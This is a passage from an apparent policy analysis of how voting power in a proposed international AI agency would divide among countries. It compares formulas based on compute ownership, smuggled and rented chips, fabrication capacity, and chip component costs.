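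Google's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder reported 15 million in early January 2026, but that count probably covered sales only up to the autumn. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, 15 million would grow to 20 million in one quarter. The calculations below use 20 million because the ownership and smuggling estimates both describe the end of 2025.

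Some of the other 24% also belongs to American companies, including xAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. xAI owned most of the chips it used and had about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that builds on Epoch's data, attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents to the main American cloud providers.

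| Owners counted as American | United States | China | All others | US can pass alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five largest | 71% | Just over 5% | About 24% | More than half, two-thirds |
| The five largest and xAI | About 74% | Just over 5% | About 21% | More than half, two-thirds |
| Main cloud providers, 16 million H100-equivalents | About 80% | Just over 5% | About 15% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |

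The last row is the most realistic because the first two leave out companies that are clearly American. Even without the 16 million figure, the United States would need only 200,000 more H100-equivalents from all its remaining companies combined to get from 74% to 75%. China cannot block a decision on its own in any row.

The rest of the world may also lose its veto. By location, countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the votes, so they can block a decision that needs 85% if they vote together. By ownership they have about 15%, and probably slightly less, because China's share is a little over 5%. If they do have less, the United States and China could pass anything together, but the figures are too rounded to be sure.

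Uncertainty about Google's own chips has much less effect on the five companies' share. Epoch estimates that these chips amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, but the world total changes with that estimate, so the share only varies between about 70% and 72%.

### Which hosts lose votes

Epoch's ownership data do not cover location, so they cannot show how much each host country would lose, but they allow a rough estimate of the total. At the end of 2025, the United States hosted between 67% and 75% of the world's AI computing power, depending on the estimate. If American companies owned 80%, they held between 5% and 13% of the world total, or 1 million to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, in other countries. The amount would be larger if foreign companies also owned chips in the United States.

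Malaysia would be the clearest loser among the hosts under an owner rule, because it would get no votes for the data centres there that belong to American companies or Megaspeed. Other countries, possibly including the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Gulf states, would lose votes for any data centres owned by American cloud companies. Countries with their own cloud companies would keep more votes.

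The November export rule may widen the gap, because American companies can bring chips into Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand without the licence that their competitors need. As the data centres open, these countries would gain votes under a host rule, while the American share would grow under an owner rule. Under an owner rule, the hosts would have good reason not to join, because they would be asked to supply electricity and admit inspectors for an agency in which they had little say.

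China's share also falls, from about 10% by location to just over 5% by ownership. Most of the difference seems to come from smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out, and probably not from foreign owners.

Treaty drafters would also need a stricter definition of ownership than Epoch AI's informal one. Epoch AI notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres and will jointly own Meta's planned Hyperion site. If a foreign fund owned half of such a site, its government could claim half of the votes based on the site's computing power. Counting all of that power towards the country where the company controlling the chips has its headquarters would avoid this dispute, but the company could still transfer the votes by moving its headquarters to another country.

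### How many chips smugglers took to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch therefore sees about a 5% chance that the true number is above 1.6 million. The estimate comes from two calculations of the same quantity with opposite starting points.

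Epoch based its diversion estimate on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from the legitimate supply chain or went missing. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

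Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, make up almost 90% of the alleged total. The estimate depends even more on the adjustment for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter, and the estimate is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%. The middle value is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which seems a weak basis, though it is hard to think of a better one.

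The resale estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers need to advertise. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold, normally between about 200 and 12,000 a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

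The two medians are close, which is reassuring, but the calculations are not fully independent because some cases appear in both. The Supermicro servers may also be among the chips that reporters saw on sale in China. Epoch's final estimate averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, so the final upper end is 1.6 million, compared with 2.3 million for the resale method alone.

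Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch's. The think tank CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, while Epoch's median for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in all, or 2.3% of the world total.

### Could smuggled chips give China a veto?

The world total of 20 million already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them before they were smuggled. Assigning them to China therefore takes votes from other owners and leaves the total unchanged. The table adds them to the roughly 5% that Chinese companies own legally.

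| Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | China's owned share with these chips | China can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5% | About 6.5% | None |
| 660,000 (median) | 3.3% | About 8.5% | None |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 8.0% | About 13% | None |
| 2.3 million (high end, resale method alone) | 11.5% | About 17% | 85% |

China would need almost 2 million smuggled H100-equivalents to pass the 15% needed for a veto. Epoch's smuggling report implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million, slightly larger than the one used here, but even with that stock, the high end of the smuggling estimate would bring China only to 14%. A Chinese veto is possible, but Epoch's final estimate puts the chance below 5%.

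The smuggling figure and the world total have to be from the same date. Dividing the smuggling figure of 1.6 million by the older world total of 15 million gives 10.7%, and adding China's 5% makes 15.7%. China would then seem to have a veto, but only because the smuggling figure is a few months newer than the world total.

Hosted compute needs a different test, because the import data may already include smuggled chips. If the data covered only legal imports and Chinese production, China's share should be close to the 5% or 6% in the ownership data. Its share is about 10%, and the difference of 4 or 5 points is somewhat larger than the median smuggling estimate. Differences in method and date could explain part of the gap, but the import data probably include many of the smuggled chips.

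The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records supports the same conclusion. At the average price in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median. Smugglers who misdescribe their goods leave no such gap in the records. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment between two Asian countries that had been declared as electric components.

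An agency should not add the full smuggling estimate to China's hosted share, because that would count many chips twice. With the high-end estimate, the total would be 18%, enough for a veto. For China's share to actually exceed 15%, the import data would have to omit chips equal to more than 5 percentage points, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is more than the entire median estimate of smuggled chips and nearly two-thirds of the high-end estimate.

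A separate estimate also puts China below the line. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates China's total at 2.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on both supply and demand. That is 12.5% to 14% of a world total of 20 million. If the estimate is for a later date than the world total, the world total had grown by then and China's share was smaller.

Smuggling also inflates the shares of countries that chips pass through. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Running them would take over 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. A formula based on import records alone could give Thailand votes for servers that had already left the country, though an agency that compared imports with electricity supply might notice the mismatch.

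### Votes by use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or 31% of the world total. Epoch gives no figures for Chinese developers and no national totals.

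Much of this renting moves no votes between countries, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, rent mainly from American companies. It is harder to tell who uses the other 69%. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, and its DeepMind laboratory uses about a third of them. The rest runs Google's other products or serves cloud customers, some of whom are presumably foreign. Epoch's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders know little about how Google divides its computing power.

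A treaty would also have to define "user". In 2025, OpenAI spent about half of its computing power on research and training and half on serving around a billion people. If the user is the company, all of OpenAI's computing power counts for the United States. If the user is the person asking the question, half of it, over 4% of the world total, would be split among the countries where OpenAI's customers live. A formula for governing frontier AI should probably treat the company as the user, since the company decides what to train and release.

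The post on cloud rentals estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, but its main conclusion is that nobody knows the amount. The upper figure is the most that could be available after American laboratories have taken their share. It is hard to believe as an estimate of actual use because it exceeds what the five American developers use together.

Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put American use of AI computing power at about eight times Chinese use in December 2026, counting what Chinese companies rent overseas. If votes were divided in that ratio, China would have too few for a veto. It would hold at most one-ninth of the total, or 11.1%, and any votes for other countries would lower its share.

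| Basis for China's use | China's share | China can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal chips, median smuggling, 670,000 rented | About 12% | None |
| Legal chips, median smuggling, 9 million rented | About 53% | All four thresholds |
| Grunewald's "almost half", applied to legal chips at the end of 2025 | About 10% | None |
| Eight to one | At most 11.1% | None |

If smuggling matched the median estimate, China would get a veto under an 85% voting threshold by renting more than about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The first and third rows are slightly inconsistent, because 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 rented chips would already be more than half of China's computing power. Huawei's production in 2026 may explain the difference, or one of the estimates may be too high.

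If countries other than the United States and China use 18% of computing power, the same as their share by location, the eight-to-one ratio gives the United States 73% and China 9%, almost the same as the distribution by location. The United States would reach 75% if the other countries used less than about 15.6%.

A rule that counted rented computing power toward the user's country would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much each one rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a similar scheme and argues that the American government cannot know how China uses rented chips without one. The companies' figures would determine countries' votes, and a Chinese developer that rented through a Singaporean subsidiary would count toward China's total only if someone traced the subsidiary to its parent.

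The United States could also change the result by itself. The Commerce Department bureau behind the November rule says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading export controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. If Washington refused a licence to the American company in Malaysia, China would lose the votes for that data centre under a user rule, but Malaysia would keep them under a host rule and the United States under an owner rule.

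## Votes by chip fabrication capacity

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but factories in Taiwan made most of the chips. If an agency based votes on chip production, voting power would move from the countries that run AI chips to the countries that make them.

The division of votes depends on which chips count. If all chips count, China has about 30% of the votes, more than any other country, and the United States has less than 10%. If only AI chips count, China has about 1% and Taiwan has about 90%, enough to pass every decision alone, even those that require 85% of the votes.

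### What a chip factory makes

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that another plant later cuts into chips. The usual measure of a fab's size is the number of wafers it can start each month. The industry labels each generation of its manufacturing processes with a length in nanometres (nm). The labels are now partly marketing, but a lower number means smaller transistors, so a chip of the same size can do more calculations with less electricity. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, data-centre AI chips come from 3, 4 and 5 nm processes. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all buy such wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Most of the world's fabs can't make chips this advanced. They make other kinds, such as chips that manage power in cars, and a plain wafer count gives these the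 same weight as Nvidia's processors.

### Every wafer

The fullest regional figures come from SEMI (2024), the industry association for chip equipment and manufacturing. They are forecasts for 2025, in millions of wafers a month, with other wafer sizes converted by area to 8-inch equivalents.

| Member or region | Wafers a month (millions) | Vote share | Can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
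| China | 10.1 | 30.0% | 75%, 85% |
| Taiwan | 5.8 | 17.2% | 85% |
| South Korea | 5.4 | 16.0% | 85% |
| Japan | 4.7 | 13.9% | None |
| Americas (mainly the United States) | 3.2 | 9.5% | None |
| Europe and the Middle East | 2.7 | 8.0% | None |
| Southeast Asia | 1.8 | 5.3% | None |

No region can pass a decision alone. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and China opposes it, every other region has to support it, because China and any one other region, even Southeast Asia, together hold more than a third. The United States would have had a much larger share of the votes in 1990, when it had around 37% of the world's capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecasts that the US share will recover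 to 14% by 2032, just short of what it would need to veto a decision requiring 85% of the votes.

The SEMI figures used here don't list Germany, the Netherlands or the Gulf states separately. The OECD counts about 2 million wafers a month for the whole European Union, or 6% of SEMI's world total, so Germany and the Netherlands together must have less than 6%. The Middle East's production is mostly in Israel, and the Gulf states would get practically no votes.

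The forecast is old, but SEMI's newer *World Fab Forecast* (2026) also shows China with the largest capacity in both 2026 and 2027. The size of China's lead is less certain. *The Chip Landscape* (Kotasthane, 2025) puts China's capacity at about 12 to 13 million wafers a month, based on the OECD's charts. If the other figures in the table stayed the same, this would give China 34% to 36% of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a two-thirds majority on its own. The OECD's count for Japan is also higher than SEMI's, so China's true share could be above or below one-third. The OECD also warns that commercial databases probably undercount China's capacity, because Chinese fabs disclose little and the databases are slow to add new fabs.

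Counting only 12-inch wafers, which newer fabs use, would give China a smaller share of the votes. An earlier SEMI forecast of 12-inch capacity in 2026 gave China 25%, South Korea 23% and Taiwan 21%. With exactly 25%, China could no longer block a decision that needs 75%, because the other members would hold the remaining 75%.

An agency could also count only foundries, which make chips that other companies design. TrendForce gives Taiwan 46% of world foundry capacity in 2023 and China 26%, as Semiconductor Digest reports. The research company Yole gives Taiwan half that share, 23%, with China at 21% and South Korea at 19%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030*. Yole probably includes more of Samsung's factories. Taiwan alone could block decisions that need a two-thirds majority under TrendForce's figure, but only those that need 85% under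 Yole's.

### Advanced logic

AI processors are logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data or manage power. The OECD classes logic chips below 20 nm as advanced. It puts monthly capacity for these chips in September 2025 at 1.55 million wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, and Kotasthane reads 0.39 million for South Korea from the same chart. The OECD also counts 48 advanced logic fabs worldwide, averaging 72,000 wafers a month each, which implies a world total of about 3.46 million.

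The other column uses TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024), which covers only foundry capacity at 16 nm and below.

| Member | All fabs below 20 nm (September 2025) | Foundries at 16 nm and below (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 44.8% | 66% |
| United States | 24.3% | 10% |
| South Korea | 11.3% | 11% |
| China | 11.3% | 9% |
| All others, including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and the Gulf states | 8.3% | 4% |

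China loses its veto in both columns. In the first column, Taiwan can block two-thirds decisions alone but can't pass any decision alone. In the second, it has a majority and is less than a percentage point short of two-thirds. The American share differs most between the columns, presumably because Intel has large factories in the United States that mainly make its own processors. With 24.3% of the votes, the United States is just short of a veto at the 75% threshold. A treaty's definition of a foundry could therefore matter more to the United States than building several new factories.

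Both columns are still too broad for AI, since they include processes several generations old. AI chips need a technique that uses extreme-ultraviolet light, and TrendForce gave Taiwan 80% of that capacity, according to van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. With 80% of the votes, Taiwan could pass decisions alone at every threshold except 85%.

### Wafers for AI chips

The only recent breakdown by country for AI chips alone is in *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on who owns Chinese businesses.

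| Member | Share of AI chip fabrication, 2025 | Can pass alone at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | About 90% | All four thresholds |
| South Korea | About 6% | None |
| United States | About 3% | None |
| China | About 1% | None |
| Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and the Gulf states | About 0% | None |

There would be little point in holding votes with these shares, because Taiwan would have 90% and all the other members together 10%. If the other members let it join, Taiwan alone could pass even a decision that needs 85%. It could set the limits on training runs, order inspections of American data centres and amend the treaty.

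The briefing is a weak source for such a strong result. It doesn't state its unit or how the shares were calculated. It also gives 90% as TSMC's share of leading-edge fabrication in general, so the figure may not be specific to AI. Epoch AI's hub on chip components is more careful, but it can't replace the briefing because it doesn't divide wafers by country or cover other manufacturers. It uses TSMC's revenue to calculate how many wafers each American chip designer uses.

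Taiwan's dominance is surely real, since the four big American designers all use TSMC. China's 1% is much less certain if votes follow wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's largest foundry, in its baseline scenario. TSMC's 3 nm output is growing from about 125,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 180,000 at the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. The Decoder reports that just under 60% of this output goes to AI. That makes roughly 90,000 AI wafers a month. China's 20,000 would be 18% of the combined total, enough to veto decisions that require an 85% majority.

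China's true share is lower because TSMC also makes many AI chips at 4 nm. TSMC's AI wafers probably total more than about 113,000 a month, which would put China's share below 15% but still far above 1%. SMIC's older process produces fewer and weaker chips per wafer, so a formula that counted wafers would reward China for inefficient production.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

If votes followed the computing power of the chips, China's share would shrink again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei's output equals about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This assumes that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and will make 4 million in 2027. Other companies also make AI chips, so Huawei's share of world production is even smaller.

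Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and to get nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would put Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to nine times, so Huawei would reach only about 1%. The Council's estimate for 2026 is eight times higher than Epoch AI's, and the Council's generous assumptions about production may explain most of the difference.

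Sales suggest the upper end of the range. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. WireScreen lists $75 billion in revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business in the quarter that ended in April. If Nvidia kept that pace all year, Huawei's AI chip revenue would be 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. However, sales are a poor measure of production because Huawei has little foreign competition at home and can charge higher prices.

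Some of Huawei's chips were made in Taiwan. WireScreen cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that about 2.9 million pieces of TSMC silicon reached Huawei through an intermediary. A formula based on where chips are fabricated would give Taiwan the votes for them.

Memory supply, rather than factory capacity, seems to limit Huawei's output of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it used all its advanced lines for them. If the agency based votes on factory capacity, China would therefore get votes for AI chips that nobody can finish without more memory.

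### How far Arizona has moved Taiwan's share

By late 2026, American production has probably reduced Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chip capacity by about two percentage points. SEMI (2025) expected world capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 1.16 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2026. The table compares some of the main production lines with that total.

| Production line | Wafers a month, 2026 | Share of world capacity |
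| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, 3 nm, Taiwan | About 180,000 | 15.5% |
| TSMC, 2 nm, Taiwan | About 90,000 | 7.8% |
| SMIC, 7 nm and below, China | About 60,000 | 5.2% |
| Intel, 18A, Arizona | Up to 40,000 | 3.4% |
| TSMC, 4 nm, Arizona | 15,000 to 24,000 | 1.3% to 2.1% |

The figures for TSMC's 2 nm line and for 18A, Intel's newest process, come from Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), which also reports some estimates for 2 nm as high as 140,000. The Arizona range is one analyst's estimate, from Wccftech's *TSMC Crosses 90% 2nm Yields*. The rest of the total is mostly older TSMC lines and Samsung and Intel factories. South Korea's capacity for all logic below 20 nm equals about 173,000 12-inch wafers, so Samsung's Korean factories must have less than 15% of capacity at 7 nm and below.

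In 2026, TSMC is adding about 55,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity in Taiwan, more than twice the full capacity of its first Arizona fab, not counting the new 2 nm factories. The second Arizona fab was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second fab should start production in the second half of 2027, so the American share is unlikely to rise much before then.

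For AI chips the effect may already be larger. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* says the Arizona fab makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors as well as chips for Apple. WireScreen labels its 90% "Taiwan (TSMC)", so it may have counted Arizona's wafers as Taiwanese. If the world uses 100,000 to 150,000 AI wafers a month, which is a guess, counting just over 5,000 to 7,500 of them as American instead would bring Taiwan below 85%. That is between a fifth and a half of what the Arizona fab makes. Taiwan might therefore have lost its power to pass every decision alone, although it would still be well above 75% unless Arizona made almost nothing but AI chips.

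### Factories abroad

Counting fabs by owner instead of location would give Taiwan the votes for TSMC's factories in Arizona, and South Korea the votes for Samsung's factories in Texas and China. Van Gerven reports that TrendForce expected Taiwan to have 60% of advanced foundry capacity in 2027 and the United States 17%, with TSMC and Samsung owning more than half of the US capacity. Counted by owner, the US share would be less than 8.5%. If TSMC owned at least 6.7 of the 17 percentage points located in the United States, Taiwan would have at least two-thirds of the votes and could pass major decisions alone.

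In the count of all wafers, assigning votes by company ownership instead of factory location matters most to South Korea, which has only one percentage point more than it needs for a veto at 85% if votes follow location. China would lose some votes to South Korea for the memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own there. It would still keep its veto at 75% unless foreign companies owned more than about 1.7 million of its 10.1 million wafers a month. They probably own less than that, because the OECD counts 2.37 million wafers of ordinary memory in China, and Chinese companies own much of that.

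Smaller producers have more to lose. Foreign companies built most of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland, according to the OECD. Germany would lose the votes for TSMC's plant in Dresden, though that plant will not make AI chips. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) lists it at 12 to 28 nm.

A fab owner's nationality can be hard to establish. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands and has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, but its fabs are in Singapore, France and Italy. Most databases list it as Swiss or Italian, though the Netherlands could claim its votes under a rule based on incorporation. The Gulf's only real claim also depends on how ownership is defined. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, is the majority shareholder of GlobalFoundries, an American company with factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore. If votes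 followed shareholders, the United Arab Emirates would get GlobalFoundries' votes despite having no fabs on its territory.

A third possibility is to credit the country where the chip's designer is based. WireScreen puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 85% and AMD's at about 6%. The United States would then have at least 91% of the votes, based on largely the same wafers that would give Taiwan 90% if votes were divided by fabrication. A reasonable argument for this rule is that Nvidia decides what to order and who gets the chips, although an agency that wanted to stop production would have to do so at the factory.

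### Working and announced fabs

The OECD's database includes 54 planned fabs and 53 under construction. Kotasthane read each country's planned growth from its charts. Applying that growth to SEMI's 2025 figures changes the distribution of all wafers as follows. The last row assumes the 22% growth that the OECD data show for smaller producers.

| Member | Planned growth | Share, working fabs | Share with announced fabs |
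| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 18% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| South Korea | 41% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Taiwan | 10% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| United States (Americas) | 81% | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Japan | 14% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| All others | 22% | 13.4% | 12.9% |

Taiwan ends up with 14.99% of the votes and loses its veto at the 85% threshold, but the shortfall is much smaller than the error in the data. Germany's planned growth of 50% suggests that the 22% used for the last row may be too low, and a higher figure would reduce Taiwan's share slightly further. China keeps its veto at the 75% threshold.

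In advanced logic, counting announced fabs helps the United States more. The OECD lists additional capacity of 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States, 0.47 million in Taiwan and 0.52 million in the other leading countries. If all of this planned capacity counted, Taiwan's share would fall from 44.8% to 39.9% and the American share would rise from 24.3% to 28.8%. The United States could then block decisions that need 75% of the vote, even while the new fabs were not yet producing chips.

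Those figures date from September 2025, and the announced plans have grown since. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its existing American commitment of $165 billion, for a total of 12 fabs in Arizona. President Trump expected the expansion to bring the American share of the chip market to 50%. Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Neither the predicted market share nor the plant count would be much use in a voting formula. TSMC earlier planned to make about 30% of its 2 nm and more advanced chips in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.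 If TSMC were the only producer, this would leave Taiwan with about 70% of the votes, enough to pass two-thirds decisions alone but not those that need 75%.

Plans for fabs also sometimes fail. Kotasthane points out that the OECD's data still include a fab planned by the Indian company Vedanta, whose joint venture with Foxconn collapsed in 2023. India would have received votes for that fab two years after the collapse.

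The expected decline in Taiwan's share has also been delayed. In May 2024, TrendForce forecast that the island's share of advanced capacity would fall to 55% by 2027. In December 2025, it moved that date to 2030 and forecast a share of about 28% for the United States, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). An agency that allocated votes using the first forecast would have reduced Taiwan's votes three years too early. With 28% of the votes, the United States could block decisions that require a 75% or 85% majority, but Taiwan could still pass ordinary decisions alone.

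## Votes by share in memory, packaging, equipment and materials

Memory, most of it from South Korea, made up 63% of what the four big American chip designers spent on components in late 2025, while logic wafers made up only 13%. If an agency divided votes by component cost, South Korea would have almost exactly half of them and Taiwan most of the rest. The Netherlands and Japan would have no votes, although nobody can make these chips without Dutch and Japanese machines.

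A formula based on value added, meaning what each country's companies add to the worth of a chip, gives both countries votes again, but the Netherlands gets only 3% to 5% of the total. To claim more, it would have to argue that it is irreplaceable. Game theory has a standard way to calculate what an irreplaceable member contributes, and in the simplest case this method gives the Netherlands as many votes as the United States.

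### What else an AI chip needs

To design a chip, engineers use software that lays out its billions of transistors. American companies had 96% of the market for this software in 2019, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

A fab then builds the chip in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light dissolves parts of the photoresist, and an etching machine carves the exposed pattern into the film. The fab repeats this dozens of times.

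The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines for it. Japanese companies have a near-monopoly on the photoresists for these machines, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book by Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports, from data of around 2021, that two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that apply photoresist. American companies had 61% of the deposition equipment market in 2024 and 59% of the dry etching equipment market, according to CSET's later update.

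SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, which holds data and feeds it to the processor. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

If votes followed the packaging of leading AI chips, Taiwan would have practically all of them. Ordinary packaging is much less concentrated. According to Tung, among the ten largest contract packaging companies in 2024, Taiwanese companies had 54% of the revenue, Chinese companies 28.5% and the one American company 15.2%. Votes based on this revenue would let China block decisions that need 75%.

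### Votes by component cost

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Late in 2025, memory made up 63% of the cost, packaging 15%, logic 13% and auxiliary components 9%.

If memory carries 63% of the votes, South Korea's power depends on how much of the memory it makes.

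| South Korea's share of the memory | Its votes from memory | What it can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 23.8% | More than 15% | Block at 85% |
| More than 39.7% | More than 25% | Block at 75% and 85% |
| More than 52.9% | More than 33.3% | Block at two-thirds, 75% and 85% |
| More than 79.4% | More than 50% | Block at all four thresholds and pass decisions that need more than half |

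In the last quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57% of high-bandwidth memory revenue, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The two South Korean companies together had 79%, which is worth 49.8% of the votes.

These are shares by company, but most of the Korean companies' memory seems to come from South Korea. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates both companies' sales from the exports of the Korean provinces where they produce or package the memory. That method would hardly work if they made much of it abroad. Micron is harder to assign to a country, because it is American but Tung describes Taiwan as a core base for its high-bandwidth memory.

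The table uses the figures for late 2025. The location column puts all of Micron's production in Taiwan, which surely overstates Taiwan's share because Micron produces in several countries. It also counts all of TSMC's work as Taiwanese, including the wafers from Arizona.

| Member | By factory location | By company headquarters | By headquarters, without auxiliary components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
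| South Korea | 49.8% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| Taiwan | 41.2% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| United States | 0% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| Netherlands, Japan and China | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Auxiliary components (not assigned) | 9.0% | 9.0% | None |

South Korea falls 0.2 points short of half of the votes in the first two columns, but it may actually reach half. Counterpoint rounds to whole percentages, so South Korea's share of the memory could be between 78.5% and 79.5%, and it needs 79.4% to have half of the votes. If the agency left out the auxiliary components, South Korea would have a clear majority. If the agency used data for all of 2025 instead of the last few months, South Korea would probably have a smaller share than in the table. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in spending from 2024 to 2025. If it was half of the cost in 2024, it was about 60% in 2025, and South Korea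 would have 47% of the votes.

Micron's share fell to 18% in the second quarter of 2026, which would raise South Korea to 51.7% of the votes if memory still made up 63% of the cost. SK Hynix and Samsung are competing for first place, and Bernstein estimates that Samsung took it in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in sales to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Only Micron's share affects the division of votes, because the other two companies are both Korean. UBS expects those two to ship a combined 80% of the memory in 2027, about the same share as before.

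South Korea and Taiwan could together pass any decision if votes were allocated by factory location. If votes were allocated by headquarters, the two would hold 77.8% and need other members' votes to reach the 85% threshold. The United States, with 13.2%, could supply the missing votes but couldn't block a decision alone by withholding them.

China has no votes in this table because Epoch AI covers only the four American designers. Adding Huawei's chips would give China a small share of the votes, because Huawei makes so few.

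### Votes for high prices

Component cost measures what buyers pay, so a supplier gains votes when scarcity raises the price of its product. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, memory took its place in 2025, and advanced logic may become a more serious constraint over the next few years. Memory's share of component cost rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Some of that increase came from chips using more memory, as Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. But a shortage can also increase memory's share by raising its price, even if suppliers sell no more of it.

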